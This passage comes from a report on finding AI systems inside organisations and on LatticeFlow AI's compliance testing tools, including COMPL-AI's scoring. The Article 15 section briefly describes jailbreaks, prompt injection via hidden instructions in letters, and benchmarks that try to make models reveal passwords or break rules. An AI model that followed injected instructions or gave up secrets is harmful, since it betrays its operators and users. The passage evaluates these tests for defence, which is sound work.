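CloudSphere has separate support articles on how iQSonar finds DB2, an IBM database, and WebLogic, an Oracle program for running business applications. So iQSonar had ways to recognise particular products, but a customer can't infer from them whether AI Sonar recognises a given model server. New AI programs appear often, and someone has to write and test a fingerprint for each one. Until that's done, the claims team's program might show up only as an unfamiliar process.

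Even a perfect match identifies only the program and perhaps the model, so the insurer still has to ask what the claims team uses them for.

### Merging duplicates and mapping connections

The same server may turn up more than once if it has two network addresses, or if it appears both in the network scan and in a list from the software that manages the company's virtual machines. To deal with this, iQuate's iQSonar used unchanging identifiers. Red Hat combines several identifiers, including MAC addresses, which iQuate considered inadequate on their own.

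A careless merge can also list two AI systems as one. If the claims team copies its virtual server to try out a second model, the copy may carry some of the same identifiers as the original. Red Hat compares creation dates and other details to tell such copies apart.

Finally, the scanner maps the connections between systems. Scanners commonly do this by reading the list of open connections on each machine and looking for addresses in configuration files. CloudSphere has advertised dependency maps for years but does not explain in its product descriptions how it builds them. In the insurer's case, a map would show a link between the model server and the claims database. This may be the scan's most valuable result, since it shows that the language model on the spare server can probably read customers' letters.

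The map also has limits. If the claims team fetches its letters at two in the morning, a scan at noon may find no open connection to the database. Finding a connection also doesn't show which records pass through it.

### What is public about AI Sonar

LatticeFlow AI describes AI Sonar's functions only in general terms, and has not explained what it means by a "continuously updated" catalogue of AI assets. If AI Sonar relies on repeated scans, as iQSonar did, it could miss a model that a team runs and deletes between scans. A weekly scan, for example, could miss a model that existed for only three days.

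In *AI Risk Management*, which refers readers to the AI Sonar purchase, LatticeFlow AI promises to catalogue the models, datasets and pipelines in each AI system, along with agents' configurations, tool connections and permissions. *The AI Governance Platform to Control AI Risk*, also from LatticeFlow AI, has a shorter list, covering endpoints (the addresses at which systems accept requests), data sources and connected components. Neither list separates what AI Sonar finds from what LatticeFlow AI's other software contributes.

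The scan described above would not be enough to find some of these items. For instance, an AI agent's permissions are often stored in a cloud service or in the system that manages the company's accounts. To find them, a scanner would need permission to query that service or system. AI Sonar may well do this, but LatticeFlow AI has not published its method.

Berry (2026), in *The Industry’s First End-to-End, Evidence-Based AI Governance Platform*, writes that AI Sonar inventories models, maps their dependencies and links them to business services. Dependency maps and business services were also Illuminate360's main selling points, which slightly supports the idea that the two products share technology, though the article is promotional. Berry also lists employees' use of ChatGPT among the hidden AI that the acquisition uncovers, but doesn't explain how. A scan of the insurer's servers would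 not reveal an employee using a chatbot in a browser, so AI Sonar would need another technique to find it.

The most important missing information is a list of the AI products that AI Sonar recognises and any measure of its accuracy. A buyer would want to know what share of the AI systems on a real network AI Sonar finds, how many of its findings are false, and how both figures change when it cannot log in. LatticeFlow AI has published none of these figures and has named no customers for AI Sonar. Its July 2026 announcement, *LatticeFlow AI Launches a Single Platform to Control AI Risk*, included AI discovery but did not name AI Sonar or explain how the scanning works.

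A prospective customer could test AI Sonar by setting up a dozen AI systems on its own network before a trial and counting how many the tool finds. These could include one that accepts only local requests and one on a machine with no shared password.

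## Ways of finding AI systems and what each one misses

Companies can look for AI systems on their servers, in web traffic, on employees' devices, in cloud accounts, in sign-in records and in source code. Each method relies on different records, so each misses different things. For example, an insurer that scans its own servers may find a language model its claims team installed on a spare machine, but it won't find an adjuster who pastes customer letters into a public chatbot. Most methods also depend on a list of known AI products, which someone has to keep up to date.

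### Web traffic and domain-name logs

Many companies send their employees' web traffic through a proxy, a server that passes requests on to the internet and can record or block them. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, sells one called Gateway. *Unmasking the Unseen*, by Kagan and Steinberger, describes how Cloudflare uses it to find AI. When an employee opens a website, Gateway compares the hostname, the site's name on the internet, with Cloudflare's definitions of known applications. It also logs the person, device, location and amount of data. The customer gets a report of who uses which AI applications and can mark each application as approved, unapproved or in review.

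To get this report, the customer has to turn on TLS inspection, in which the proxy decrypts web traffic, examines it and encrypts it again. This gives the employer a lot of power for the sake of a list of applications, because it provides technical access to the contents of the traffic.

Logging domain-name lookups is less intrusive than decrypting web traffic. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address on a DNS server. A company can log these lookups and compare the site names with a list of AI services. The logs show which machine looked up which AI service and when, but not what the employee did on the site or how much data they sent.

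Neither kind of log helps find a service that is missing from the list. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that Microsoft's traffic-based product has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and by design cannot discover any others. They add that a proxy detects a connection but not the program behind it, so an approved application and an employee's home-made script look the same if they call the same model provider. A proxy also misses laptops outside the office unless they still send their traffic through it. A model that runs entirely on a laptop produces no web traffic when someone uses it.

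AI features inside bought software are also hard to spot in the log, because they may use the same hostname as the rest of the product. If a claims-handling website adds an AI summary button, for example, the log may look much as it did before.

### Software on employees' devices

A program on each laptop can detect much more, including which applications are running or installed, which browser extensions the employee has added and which AI services each application contacts. It then compares these with known AI tools or patterns typical of AI, and reports the tool, the device and the user.

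Some products also read what employees type. SiliconANGLE's *Lanai's edge-based observability agents* (2025) describes software from the startup Lanai that runs small detection models on the employee's device to analyse prompts and responses. Lanai claims this works in any application, including personal chatbot accounts and AI features in products such as Salesforce, without a fixed list of tools. If so, it covers two of the cases that are hardest to detect from traffic logs. Lanai's evidence is a set of customer stories, such as one about a healthcare organisation that had approved five AI tools while its staff used 34. The stories don't show how many tools the software missed.

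Reading prompts is also a serious form of staff monitoring. Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis's open-source program for Windows laptops, is less intrusive because it never reads prompts or file contents. It looks for a program that contacts a known AI service and runs commands on the machine, and combines this with traces such as settings files and installed packages.

Software installed on devices can find AI systems only on those devices, so it misses employees' own phones and secret servers. It also misses agents that run in a provider's cloud, because they leave nothing on the laptop.

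### Cloud accounts

A company that rents AI services from Amazon or Microsoft can query the provider's programming interface for the models and agents in its account. False alarms should be rare because the provider's records already label these as models or agents.

*New Features* (2025), from the American security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes two ways of examining a cloud agent. "Configuration discovery" means reading the agent's name and description, the model it runs on, the knowledge it can consult and the tools it can use. "Runtime interactions" are what the agent does while it works, such as calling its model, using a tool or contacting another agent.

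Suppose the insurer has an agent that answers brokers' questions and can also issue refunds. The configuration shows this permission even if the agent has never used it, while the activity log shows how often, if ever, it has issued refunds. An abandoned agent would appear in the configuration but not in recent activity. For an inventory, the configuration matters more, because the insurer needs to know about a dangerous permission before the agent uses it.

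When Palo Alto Networks released the feature in November 2025, it covered only agents built with Amazon's Bedrock service and Microsoft's equivalents on Azure. It monitored activity mainly for the Amazon agents, through their logs. The customer must also connect each cloud account to the product, so it misses any account a team opened with its own credit card. If a team installs a model by hand on an ordinary rented server, the provider may list the server but not the model.

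Comparing the provider's list with the company's own inventory can expose gaps. *AI Trust OS* (2026) gives an example in which a query checked the 31 models available in one Amazon region and found four in use. One of these, a custom classifier, was missing from the formal register and had no recorded owner or risk level. The paper describes it as a production model, but its name begins with "acme", a common placeholder company name, so this may have been a demonstration, and one example can't show how common such gaps are.

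### Sign-in and permission records

When an employee uses a work account to sign in to an AI meeting assistant, the company's identity system records the sign-in. The employee may also let the assistant read their calendar or email. A discovery tool can match the applications in these records against a list of known AI products and report who signed in, when, and what access they granted.

This method is good at showing which company data an outside AI product can reach. Vendors have started to combine it with other methods. TechInformed's *Shadow AI now needs a bill of materials* reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, is linking AI inventories to identities and cloud access.

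The records do not cover personal accounts, chatbots that need no account or models that run locally. A program may also reach a model with an API key, a secret string that works like a password, without using the company's identity system. If an AI feature added in an update uses the product's existing permissions, no new entry appears.

### Source code and the AI bill of materials

Software companies often keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages in a product. An AI bill of materials extends this to models, datasets, prompts, agents and outside AI services, along with the connections between them.

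Cisco, the American networking company, released an open-source scanner that examines code to find how an application's models, agents, tools and prompts work together. Cisco's *Know Your AI Stack* says that an ordinary software bill of materials lists packages and cloud visibility tools list deployed infrastructure, but neither shows how these parts work together. According to the documentation for Cisco's *AI BOM*, the scanner reads Python code, works out which library each function or class comes from, and looks these up in a catalogue of AI components. Cisco has since extended it to JavaScript, Java and several other languages, and to cloud environments.

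AIROM (2026), another open-source scanner, searches for model names, calls to AI providers' libraries, lists of required packages and model files. For each component it gives the file and line where it found the evidence, the technique it used and a confidence score. Twelve matches of the same rule score only slightly higher than one, because repetition adds little independent evidence. The score can reach 1.0 only when a file exactly matches known model weights.

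This detail is valuable to an auditor. If the insurer's pricing program uses a hosted model, a developer can go straight to the line that calls it. But the scanner needs access to the code, which the insurer won't have for most bought software. It may also fail to identify the model if the program reads the model's name from a setting when it starts. And a call to a model in the code doesn't prove that anyone runs that code.

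### Six AI uses at one insurer

The table applies the methods to six invented uses of AI at the insurer. "Yes" means a method would normally find the use if the insurer had set it up for the relevant devices, accounts or code. "Maybe" means the result depends on details such as passwords or hostnames. The ratings are based on how the methods work, not on tests.

| AI use | Network scan | Traffic logs | Device software | Cloud account | Sign-in records | Code scan |
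|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster's personal chatbot account, on a work laptop | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI summaries inside bought online software | No | Maybe | Maybe | No | Maybe | No |
| Claims team's model on an internal server | Yes | No | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Agent for brokers, built in a cloud service | No | No | No | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Pricing program with a library that calls a hosted model | Maybe | Maybe | No | Maybe | No | Yes |
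| Model running only on an actuary's laptop | Maybe | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Network scanning works best for finding the internal model server, which most of the other methods miss. The server sends nothing to an outside AI service, the cloud provider has no record of it, and the claims team never asked for permission. A code scan might find it, but only if the team kept its installation files in a repository that the insurer scans.

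A network scanner can find a system without identifying it correctly. ServiceNow's *Credential-less Application Discovery* (2025) describes how the company's mapping software identifies applications on machines it cannot log in to. The software runs Nmap, a free scanning program, to guess which product is answering on a port, then tries to match the result to a known type of application. If there is no match, it creates a general entry named after Nmap's reply. In one of ServiceNow's examples, a SharePoint system is listed in the inventory as "Oracle Database:http". A new kind of model server could likewise get an entry that nobody would recognise as AI.

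The laptop model is harder to find with a scan. Ollama, a popular program for running language models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, so a scanner would have to log in to the laptop while it is switched on and connected. Scanning the insurer's machines is the wrong way to find the chatbot, the bought software and the cloud agent.

If AI Sonar works mainly by scanning machines, as its history suggests, it should suit organisations that run many models on their own servers. Whether LatticeFlow AI can deliver the complete inventory it promises depends heavily on which other methods its product includes.

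### Precision and recall

A buyer judging a discovery tool needs to know its precision (the share of its findings that are correct) and its recall (the share of existing AI systems it finds).

Suppose an organisation has 100 AI systems. A tool flags 75 things as AI, and 60 of them are. Its precision is 60 / 75, or 80%, and its recall is 60 / 100, or 60%. Staff will waste time on 15 false alarms, and the other 40 systems will stay off the list.

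A vendor can usually improve precision or recall by letting the other get worse. For example, a scanner that reports every open port 8000 as AI gains recall but loses precision. Recall is probably more important for shadow AI, since someone can check and dismiss a false alarm but can't check a system that was never reported. This is true only up to a point, because people stop checking when there are too many false alarms.

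Staff can measure precision fairly easily by investigating a sample of the findings, once they agree on what counts as correct. When AIROM's developers scanned their own code, the scanner found 185 AI components, of which 180 were test fixtures (sample inputs that exist only to test the scanner). All 185 may be correct if the goal is to list AI references in the code, but if the goal is to list the AI that the finished program uses, precision is at most 5 / 185, or about 3%. AIROM now hides such fixtures from its default report but keeps them in the underlying data.

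Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the total number of systems, which a company with shadow AI does not know.

### Estimating the total from two methods

Two methods together can give a rough estimate of it. Suppose a network scan finds 40 AI systems and a code scan finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they have found 50 different systems. The network scan found 20 of the code scan's 30, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the systems, and that came to 40, the total must be about 60:

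estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

So about ten systems remain to be found. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The calculation works only if the two methods find systems independently. The most dangerous failure is when both miss the same ones. Suppose the insurer also has 40 models on laptops, which neither the network scan nor the code scan can detect. The scan results would not change and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100. The insurer would then have found only half of its AI systems while believing it had found five sixths of them.

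Poor record matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. A network scan might list a system by its address, while a code scan lists the same system by its project name. If staff match only 15 of the 20 systems that both scans found, the estimate rises to 40 × 30 / 15 = 80.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million public code repositories for the work of AI coding agents. To find commits (saved changes to code) made with Anthropic's Claude Code, they searched for Claude's own account as the author and for Claude's signature in the commit message. The account search found 28,154 commits, the signature search found about 844,000, and 21,971 appeared in both. Together, the searches found 850,157 distinct commits. The account search alone, which Khosravani and Mockus describe as the signal most adoption studies rely on, found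 only 3.3% of these.

The formula gives a total of about 1.08 million. That could well be too low, because neither search can find a commit from which a developer has removed all trace of Claude. Khosravani and Mockus make no such estimate, but treat 850,157 as a minimum and say the true recall is unknown.

Their results for OpenAI's Codex show the opposite problem. An earlier census, based on pull requests (proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or reject), found Codex in 84,704 repositories. The search of commits found 37 of them, largely because accepting a pull request often erases the agent's name from the saved change. Dividing by such a small overlap would produce a total that is far too high. The two methods should look at different records, but each needs a reasonable chance of finding the same systems.

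### Tests of detection accuracy

Canale and Soulis ran the most relevant accuracy test. On one Windows laptop, they started 12 synthetic AI agents and nine harmless programs one at a time, running the whole set five times. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as a library of Python packages, instead of an AI provider. In the table, an agent counts as found if the detector caught it in most of the five runs.

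| Detection rule | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matches a known AI product | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Script-running program with a web connection that runs commands | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Any program with a web connection that runs commands | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The product-name rule found none of the 12 agents because they were all home-made scripts with no product name, though it did recognise the real AI tools on the same laptop. The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins, but also an ordinary installation of a software package. This is good evidence that neither a list of products nor a simple rule about behaviour is enough.

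Agent Detector's perfect score is much less convincing. Canale and Soulis built the program, tested it themselves and corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results. The test included only 12 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 74% to 100%. They also scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, although the planned schedule for real use is hourly. In a separate experiment, they scanned at random moments for an agent that connected to its provider only occasionally, and caught it in 15 of 40 scans. The program also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar intermediary. Canale and Soulis disclose nearly all of this and say the test is too small to rank detectors.

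They also compare commercial approaches, including Microsoft's, but only on their design. There appears to be no published independent test of commercial AI discovery tools, including AI Sonar. A percentage in a brochure is hard to interpret without knowing who chose the systems in the test and how they knew the total.

Tests of related software give some reason for caution. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) used projects with known contents to test tools that generate ordinary software bills of materials. One of them, sbom-tool, had a precision of 14.5% and a recall of about 24%. These tools look for software packages, not AI, and one poor result is weak evidence about the rest. Still, listing packages in code should be easier than finding hidden AI across a whole company.

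### Counts of AI servers on the internet

Researchers have also counted AI servers on the public internet, which anyone can scan. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans for Ollama servers from February 2025 to February 2026, with three days of data missing. The researchers contacted Ollama's default port, 11434, across the whole range of IPv4 addresses, the older and more common kind, and counted each address that gave the expected reply.

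The daily count rose from 10,473 to 16,059 over the year and peaked at 16,821 in April 2025. In total, 152,137 different addresses appeared. The median address was visible on five days, and 26.4% appeared on only one. If AI servers inside companies came and went as quickly, a monthly scan would miss a large share of them. But servers inside companies may well be more stable, and some of the apparent turnover probably comes from servers that changed address.

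The count also leaves out servers behind firewalls, on IPv6 addresses or on non-default ports. A scanner inside a company can reach servers behind the outer firewall, but it would still miss those on other ports if it checked only the default one.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) took its numbers from FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, instead of scanning directly. The search for vLLM, another program that serves language models, required both port 8000 and the product's name in a page title, and returned 6,077 results. The search for Ollama returned 155,423 results on 20 April 2025, more than nine times the highest daily count that Xu and colleagues recorded, on 25 April.

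FOFA most likely keeps addresses it saw weeks or months earlier, since its figure is close to the total that Xu and colleagues accumulated over a year. If a company's inventory software likewise adds every AI system it finds but never removes those that have disappeared, the list will keep growing even when the number of running systems does not.

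## How LatticeFlow AI turns a rule into tests

LatticeFlow AI's older business is testing AI systems that an organisation has already found. The company takes a requirement from a law or guideline, breaks it into properties that software can measure, and runs tests for each property. Most of the difficulty is in translating the requirement into tests, because a test can run without errors and still measure something other than what the law requires.

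### From images to language models

Judging by its news archive, LatticeFlow AI moved into language models gradually. In 2023 it announced a collaboration with the US Army and a tool for fixing "blind spots", kinds of input that a model fails on. It also agreed to provide technical assessments with the firm CertifAI. In 2024 it was still publishing studies of errors in railway images and speech recordings, but it had begun working with KPMG Switzerland on AI risk assessments. Since 2025 most of its announcements have been about language models, agents and compliance.

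In October 2024 LatticeFlow AI (2024) announced a grant of about $3 million from Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, for a platform to link AI governance with technical evaluation. Innosuisse chose 33 projects from 373 applications. The grant brought the company's known funding to roughly $18 million, including the earlier $14.8 million. The project's description closely matches AI GO!, the product LatticeFlow AI launched eleven months later, so the grant probably paid for part of its development.

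### From a principle to a score

LatticeFlow AI's best-known testing work is COMPL-AI, a free framework for checking language models against the EU AI Act. The company built it with ETH Zurich and INSAIT and released it in October 2024. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) explains the method. Three of the paper's twelve authors, including Tsankov and Bielik, list LatticeFlow AI as their affiliation, and a fourth, Martin Vechev of ETH and INSAIT, is another of the company's founders.

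The researchers started with six ethical principles in the Act's introductory recitals, such as transparency, and collected the articles that give each one legal force. They restated the duties in those articles as technical requirements for a language model. For each requirement, they looked for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every benchmark produces a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores being better.

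For example, Article 50 requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The researchers turned this into a requirement called "disclosure of AI presence". To test it, they asked each model 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading, and counted how often it denied being human. Claude 3 Opus, from the American company Anthropic, scored 1.00, while Yi-34B, an open model, scored 0.36.

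The test is clear and repeatable, but it matches the law only loosely. A company could probably meet the duty with a plain notice on the screen, whatever the model answers, and a model that always answers honestly would still not inform customers who never ask.

Some duties didn't lead to a test. The researchers found that the principle of human agency and oversight sets no technical requirement for a model on its own, since it concerns how people use and supervise a whole system. They derived requirements for explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome), but found no adequate way to measure either. For some other duties, COMPL-AI uses forms to collect information such as a model's general description and the energy used to train it, although LatticeFlow AI has complained about paper checklists.

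### Cybersecurity under Article 15

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The passages that Guldimann and colleagues rely on set no minimum score, and a regulator or judge could decide case by case what counts as "appropriate".

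To make this testable, the researchers examined only the language model, without the filters, databases and access controls around it, and considered two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety rules, while a prompt injection inserts instructions that override the operator's. They called the resulting requirement "cyberattack resilience" and chose two existing benchmarks for it.

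TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players made 126,000 attacks on one another's defences. The model has a secret password and must say "access granted" only to someone who enters it. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the password or lets the attacker in without it. The score is the share of attacks that fail.

LLM RuLES tests whether a model obeys rules in 14 scenarios, such as keeping a secret or refereeing a game of rock-paper-scissors. A simulated user tries to make the model break the rules. The score is the share of test cases in which the model breaks none.

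COMPL-AI then takes plain averages at each level. It averages the two benchmark scores to get cyberattack resilience, and averages that with a second requirement, "robustness and predictability", to get a score for the principle of technical robustness and safety. The overall score is the average of five principles. The table shows these scores for two of the models that Guldimann and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Mistral-7B.

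| Level | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust benchmark | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| LLM RuLES benchmark | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Requirement: cyberattack resilience | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Requirement: robustness and predictability | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Principle: technical robustness and safety | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Overall, across five principles | 0.72 | 0.84 |

About 69% of the TensorTrust attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded, but that doesn't establish how safe a product built on the model would be. An insurer might put a filter in front of the model that stops most attacks. It might also connect the model to claimants' letters, in which an attacker could hide instructions. COMPL-AI sends the TensorTrust attacks as messages from a chat user, so it doesn't test whether the model would follow instructions hidden in a letter.

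### What the other robustness tests measure

The robustness score combines five benchmarks, and they vary in how much they reveal. One takes 500 multiple-choice questions and introduces typing errors, dialect, filler words and seven other changes. The score compares the model's accuracy before and after:

score = accuracy with changes / accuracy without changes (at most 1)

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly both times gets a perfect score, because the score measures consistency rather than accuracy. This is reasonable for a test of robustness. The eleven models with a result all scored between 0.94 and 1.00, so the benchmark hardly separated them.

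Another benchmark gives the model a yes-or-no question with its correct answer, then a slightly altered question whose correct answer is the opposite. Llama 2-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.25, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it tended to repeat the first answer. An organisation would need to know how often its users' questions take that form before deciding how much this weakness matters.

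A fairness benchmark can give a useless model a perfect score. The model being tested predicts from personal details whether someone's income is above a certain level, and the score falls if its predictions or errors differ between men and women. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score a perfect 1 because it would treat both groups identically.

### What an average can hide

Suppose an insurer is choosing between two chatbots for its customers and runs four tests on each.

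| Test | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Correct answers despite typing errors | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Equal treatment of customers | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Resistance to attack | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The averages are equal, but attackers succeed against Chatbot A 70% of the time. If the insurer required a score of at least 0.70 on every test, it would reject A and keep B.

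A single test can hide a failure in the same way. If Chatbot A sorts 900 car claims with 99% accuracy and 100 injury claims with 40% accuracy, it gets 891 + 40 = 931 of the 1,000 right. The insurer would see an accuracy of 93% and might not notice that the chatbot gets most injury claims wrong. LatticeFlow AI's early work on blind spots was meant to catch this kind of problem in image models.

The same thing happened with real scores in COMPL-AI. GPT-4 Turbo beat Mistral-7B by 0.50 on cyberattack resilience but by only 0.12 overall. If Mistral-7B had failed every cyberattack test, its overall score would have dropped only from 0.72 to about 0.70.

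Averaging in several steps gives the Act's requirements unequal weights, although Guldimann and colleagues defend plain averages on the ground that the Act does not rank them. Cyberattack resilience makes up a tenth of the overall score because it is one of two requirements in one of five principles. The test for memorised copyrighted books and the privacy test also make up a tenth each, although all twelve models scored at least 0.98 on the first and 1 on the second. The researchers don't know what was in the models' training data and have to guess what to look for, so they admit that both tests are largely ineffective. A fifth of each overall score therefore comes from tests that nearly every model was bound to pass.

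The researchers also say COMPL-AI is for developers assessing their own models, and that they did not aim to present a public leaderboard. They published the separate scores, so a careful reader can find the failures. But a public leaderboard now exists, and its readers will probably look at the overall ranking first.

### What COMPL-AI found, and how it has changed

The 2024 study tested nine open models and three closed ones, and none got perfect marks. Smaller models were generally weak on robustness, and almost all the models tested did badly on fairness. Strong general ability did not guarantee good results elsewhere. Qwen1.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did well on knowledge and coding but scored lowest on estimating how likely its own answers were to be right.

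All twelve models scored zero on traceability because none had a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-generated. COMPL-AI also automatically gives open models zero, on the grounds that current watermarking methods don't work with them.

The comparisons are rough, even though the scores are given with decimal places. The researchers copied some of the closed models' scores from developers' reports and could not run every test. Claude 3 Opus's robustness score covers only two of the five benchmarks. All twelve models are also now old, so the study is best read as a demonstration of the method.

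In LatticeFlow AI's February 2025 *DeepSeek EU AI Act Compliance Evaluation*, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek ranked last for cybersecurity on the leaderboard. These were smaller "distilled" models that DeepSeek had built on models from Meta and Alibaba, so the result may not apply to DeepSeek's main model. In September 2025, the newest files in LatticeFlow AI's public repository for the leaderboard, *compl-ai-board*, were about nine months old.

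By March 2026 the partners had rebuilt the software on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, lists 27 benchmarks, nine of which measure general capability. The new benchmarks include harder tests of mathematics and programming, and a test of whether a model is honest. Two benchmarks still cover resilience to cyberattacks. The list no longer includes tests for copyright, privacy or watermarks, but the partners describe the update as unfinished. They plan to add tests for the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

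They also warn against comparing scores from the old and new versions, even on the same benchmark. The old version often used the probability a model gave to each multiple-choice option, while the new one uses the model's written answer, so the same model can get a different score.

### Test results and legal compliance

The researchers say that passing a benchmark does not mean a model complies with the Act. They describe COMPL-AI as "not an official auditing software" and ask readers not to give its results legal weight. They add that nobody can convert the scores into firm statements about compliance until official standards exist. An outside summary, *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, also calls the framework unofficial.

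Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the twelve models complied, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about their training and data. The conclusion did not depend on a benchmark score. It is easier to show that a company has broken the law by omitting a required document than to show from test scores that it has met every duty.

Lawyers also consider evidence that a benchmark can't supply. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) used a language model to write extracts from technical documentation for AI systems. Legal experts rated how well each extract complied with the Act, from 1 to 5, and the study compared their ratings with those of language models. It treats compliance as an expert judgement about how a company designed and documented its system, which seems closer to what a regulator would do. It did not check whether COMPL-AI's tests are valid. A good score for resisting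 attacks could support an expert's judgement, but could not replace the company's plan for managing risks or its arrangements for human oversight.

LatticeFlow AI has been less careful in its marketing. When it announced AI GO! in September 2025, it wrote that Apertus, a Swiss language model it had analysed, "became the first large AI model compliant with the EU AI Act". Apertus may well have a better claim to compliance than the twelve earlier models, because its developers emphasise transparency and the earlier models failed mainly for lack of it. But the announcement did not explain how the company had overcome the obstacle that the COMPL-AI paper, co-written by its chief executive, had described eleven months earlier.

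The European Commission can now check such claims itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, access the models to evaluate them and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider could offer COMPL-AI scores as evidence, but the Commission would not have to accept them. LatticeFlow AI has said that the EU's AI Office "welcomed" COMPL-AI, which is much weaker than approval.

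### AI GO! and an early trial

AI GO! is the commercial product that runs such tests. Customers pick a ready-made set of risks, such as one for the EU AI Act, or enter their own. According to LatticeFlow AI, the software can test chatbots, language models, image models and models that work on tables of data. At launch, it was available only through an early-access programme.

A wealth management company had already used this process to test an assistant that finds and summarises investment research for staff, as described in AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025), a case study from Singapore. The company supplied its list of risks, and a joint team gathered related requirements from sources including the EU AI Act, FINMA and Singapore's financial regulator and turned them into checks. AI GO! ran the checks on the company's own machines, without an internet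 connection, and a human expert reviewed the reports.

In one check, the team looked for hallucinations, which are statements that the source documents don't support. They first gave the assistant a few relevant documents and asked for facts they contained, then repeated the questions with the full collection. If the assistant does well the first time and badly the second, it is probably failing to find the right document. If it does badly both times, the model may be misreading the documents.

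Another check compared the model's confidence with its accuracy. The team regarded a model as high-risk if it was more than 90% confident in its answers but often wrong. This matters for investment research because an adviser is less likely to double-check an answer that sounds confident.

However, for privacy reasons, the team used LatticeFlow AI's data instead of the wealth manager's real prompts and documents. It also concentrated on the underlying language model. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how the assistant handled its users' actual questions. The case study names the measurements but gives no scores.

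However, the case study acknowledges that many public benchmarks "include serious flaws that affect the result validity", and that the team often had to make significant corrections before using them. It blames academic researchers for putting new ideas and publications ahead of quality control. This criticism is directly relevant to COMPL-AI, since the trial used several of the same benchmarks, including TensorTrust and LLM RuLES. The team looked for repeated questions, wrong reference answers and questions that a model might have seen in training. These checks are sensible, but they don't address how little a password game resembles an attack on a bank.

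LatticeFlow AI made a similar complaint when it launched AI Insights, a service that evaluates language models for business use. It said many benchmarks reward developers for climbing leaderboards instead of making models safe and reliable in practice. It proposed testing models against business requirements, which should help if the customer knows its requirements.

In October 2025 LatticeFlow AI connected its testing to Vanta, whose software manages compliance records. An AI supplier can now use Vanta to show its test results to customers and regulators. This should save the supplier from answering the same questions for each customer, but it also makes it easier to circulate a reassuring summary without the details of the test.

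### AI Atlas

AI Atlas, launched in April 2026, is a free public registry that lists the requirements of laws and guidelines next to tests for them. Customers can run those tests on the LatticeFlow AI platform. At launch, the registry included Article 15 of the EU AI Act, FINMA's guidance, the security lists of the nonprofit OWASP, and MindForge, a framework that the company says focuses on model behaviour, robustness and safety.

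Tsankov said the registry works by "mapping every requirement to an executable, technical evaluation". This can't be literally true of the whole EU AI Act, because a paper Tsankov co-wrote found requirements with no adequate test. The claim is more plausible for Article 15, which mostly covers measurable properties. Even there, a program cannot determine what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for sorting job applications.

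The best argument for AI Atlas is that it is public. LatticeFlow AI presents it as an alternative to proprietary interpretations of the rules, and a lawyer who disagrees with a mapping can point to the line that seems wrong. The partners behind COMPL-AI also invite outsiders to contribute benchmarks and mappings. But publishing an interpretation doesn't make it official, and a customer who runs the tests in minutes, as the company promises, may not examine the mapping.

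LatticeFlow AI now advertises its Article 15 tests as evidence that customers can use to demonstrate compliance. Article 15 does not apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027, so customers who run the tests today are mostly preparing for it.

### The assessment of Unique AI's investment agent

LatticeFlow AI's *Investment Insights Agent* (February 2026) is the most detailed public example of the company's commercial testing. The report covers an AI agent made by Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells software to banks. The agent searches for investments that match a customer's interests, takes reasons for buying them from fact sheets, and drafts an email to the customer.

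LatticeFlow AI assessed the agent against FINMA's guidance on AI. The company had to choose the technical tests because, as it acknowledges in *Turning AI Governance Principles into Evidence for Agentic AI in Banking*, FINMA sets expectations but does not prescribe such tests.

LatticeFlow AI designed seven kinds of task, including finding one fact in a document, combining facts from several documents, reading tables, doing calculations and keeping to a particular year. Its testers connected to the agent through the same public interfaces that any bank would use.

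To mark an answer, the software splits it into separate factual claims. One of the report's examples compares return on equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' money, at Microsoft and the Swiss engineering company ABB. The correct answer contains three claims:

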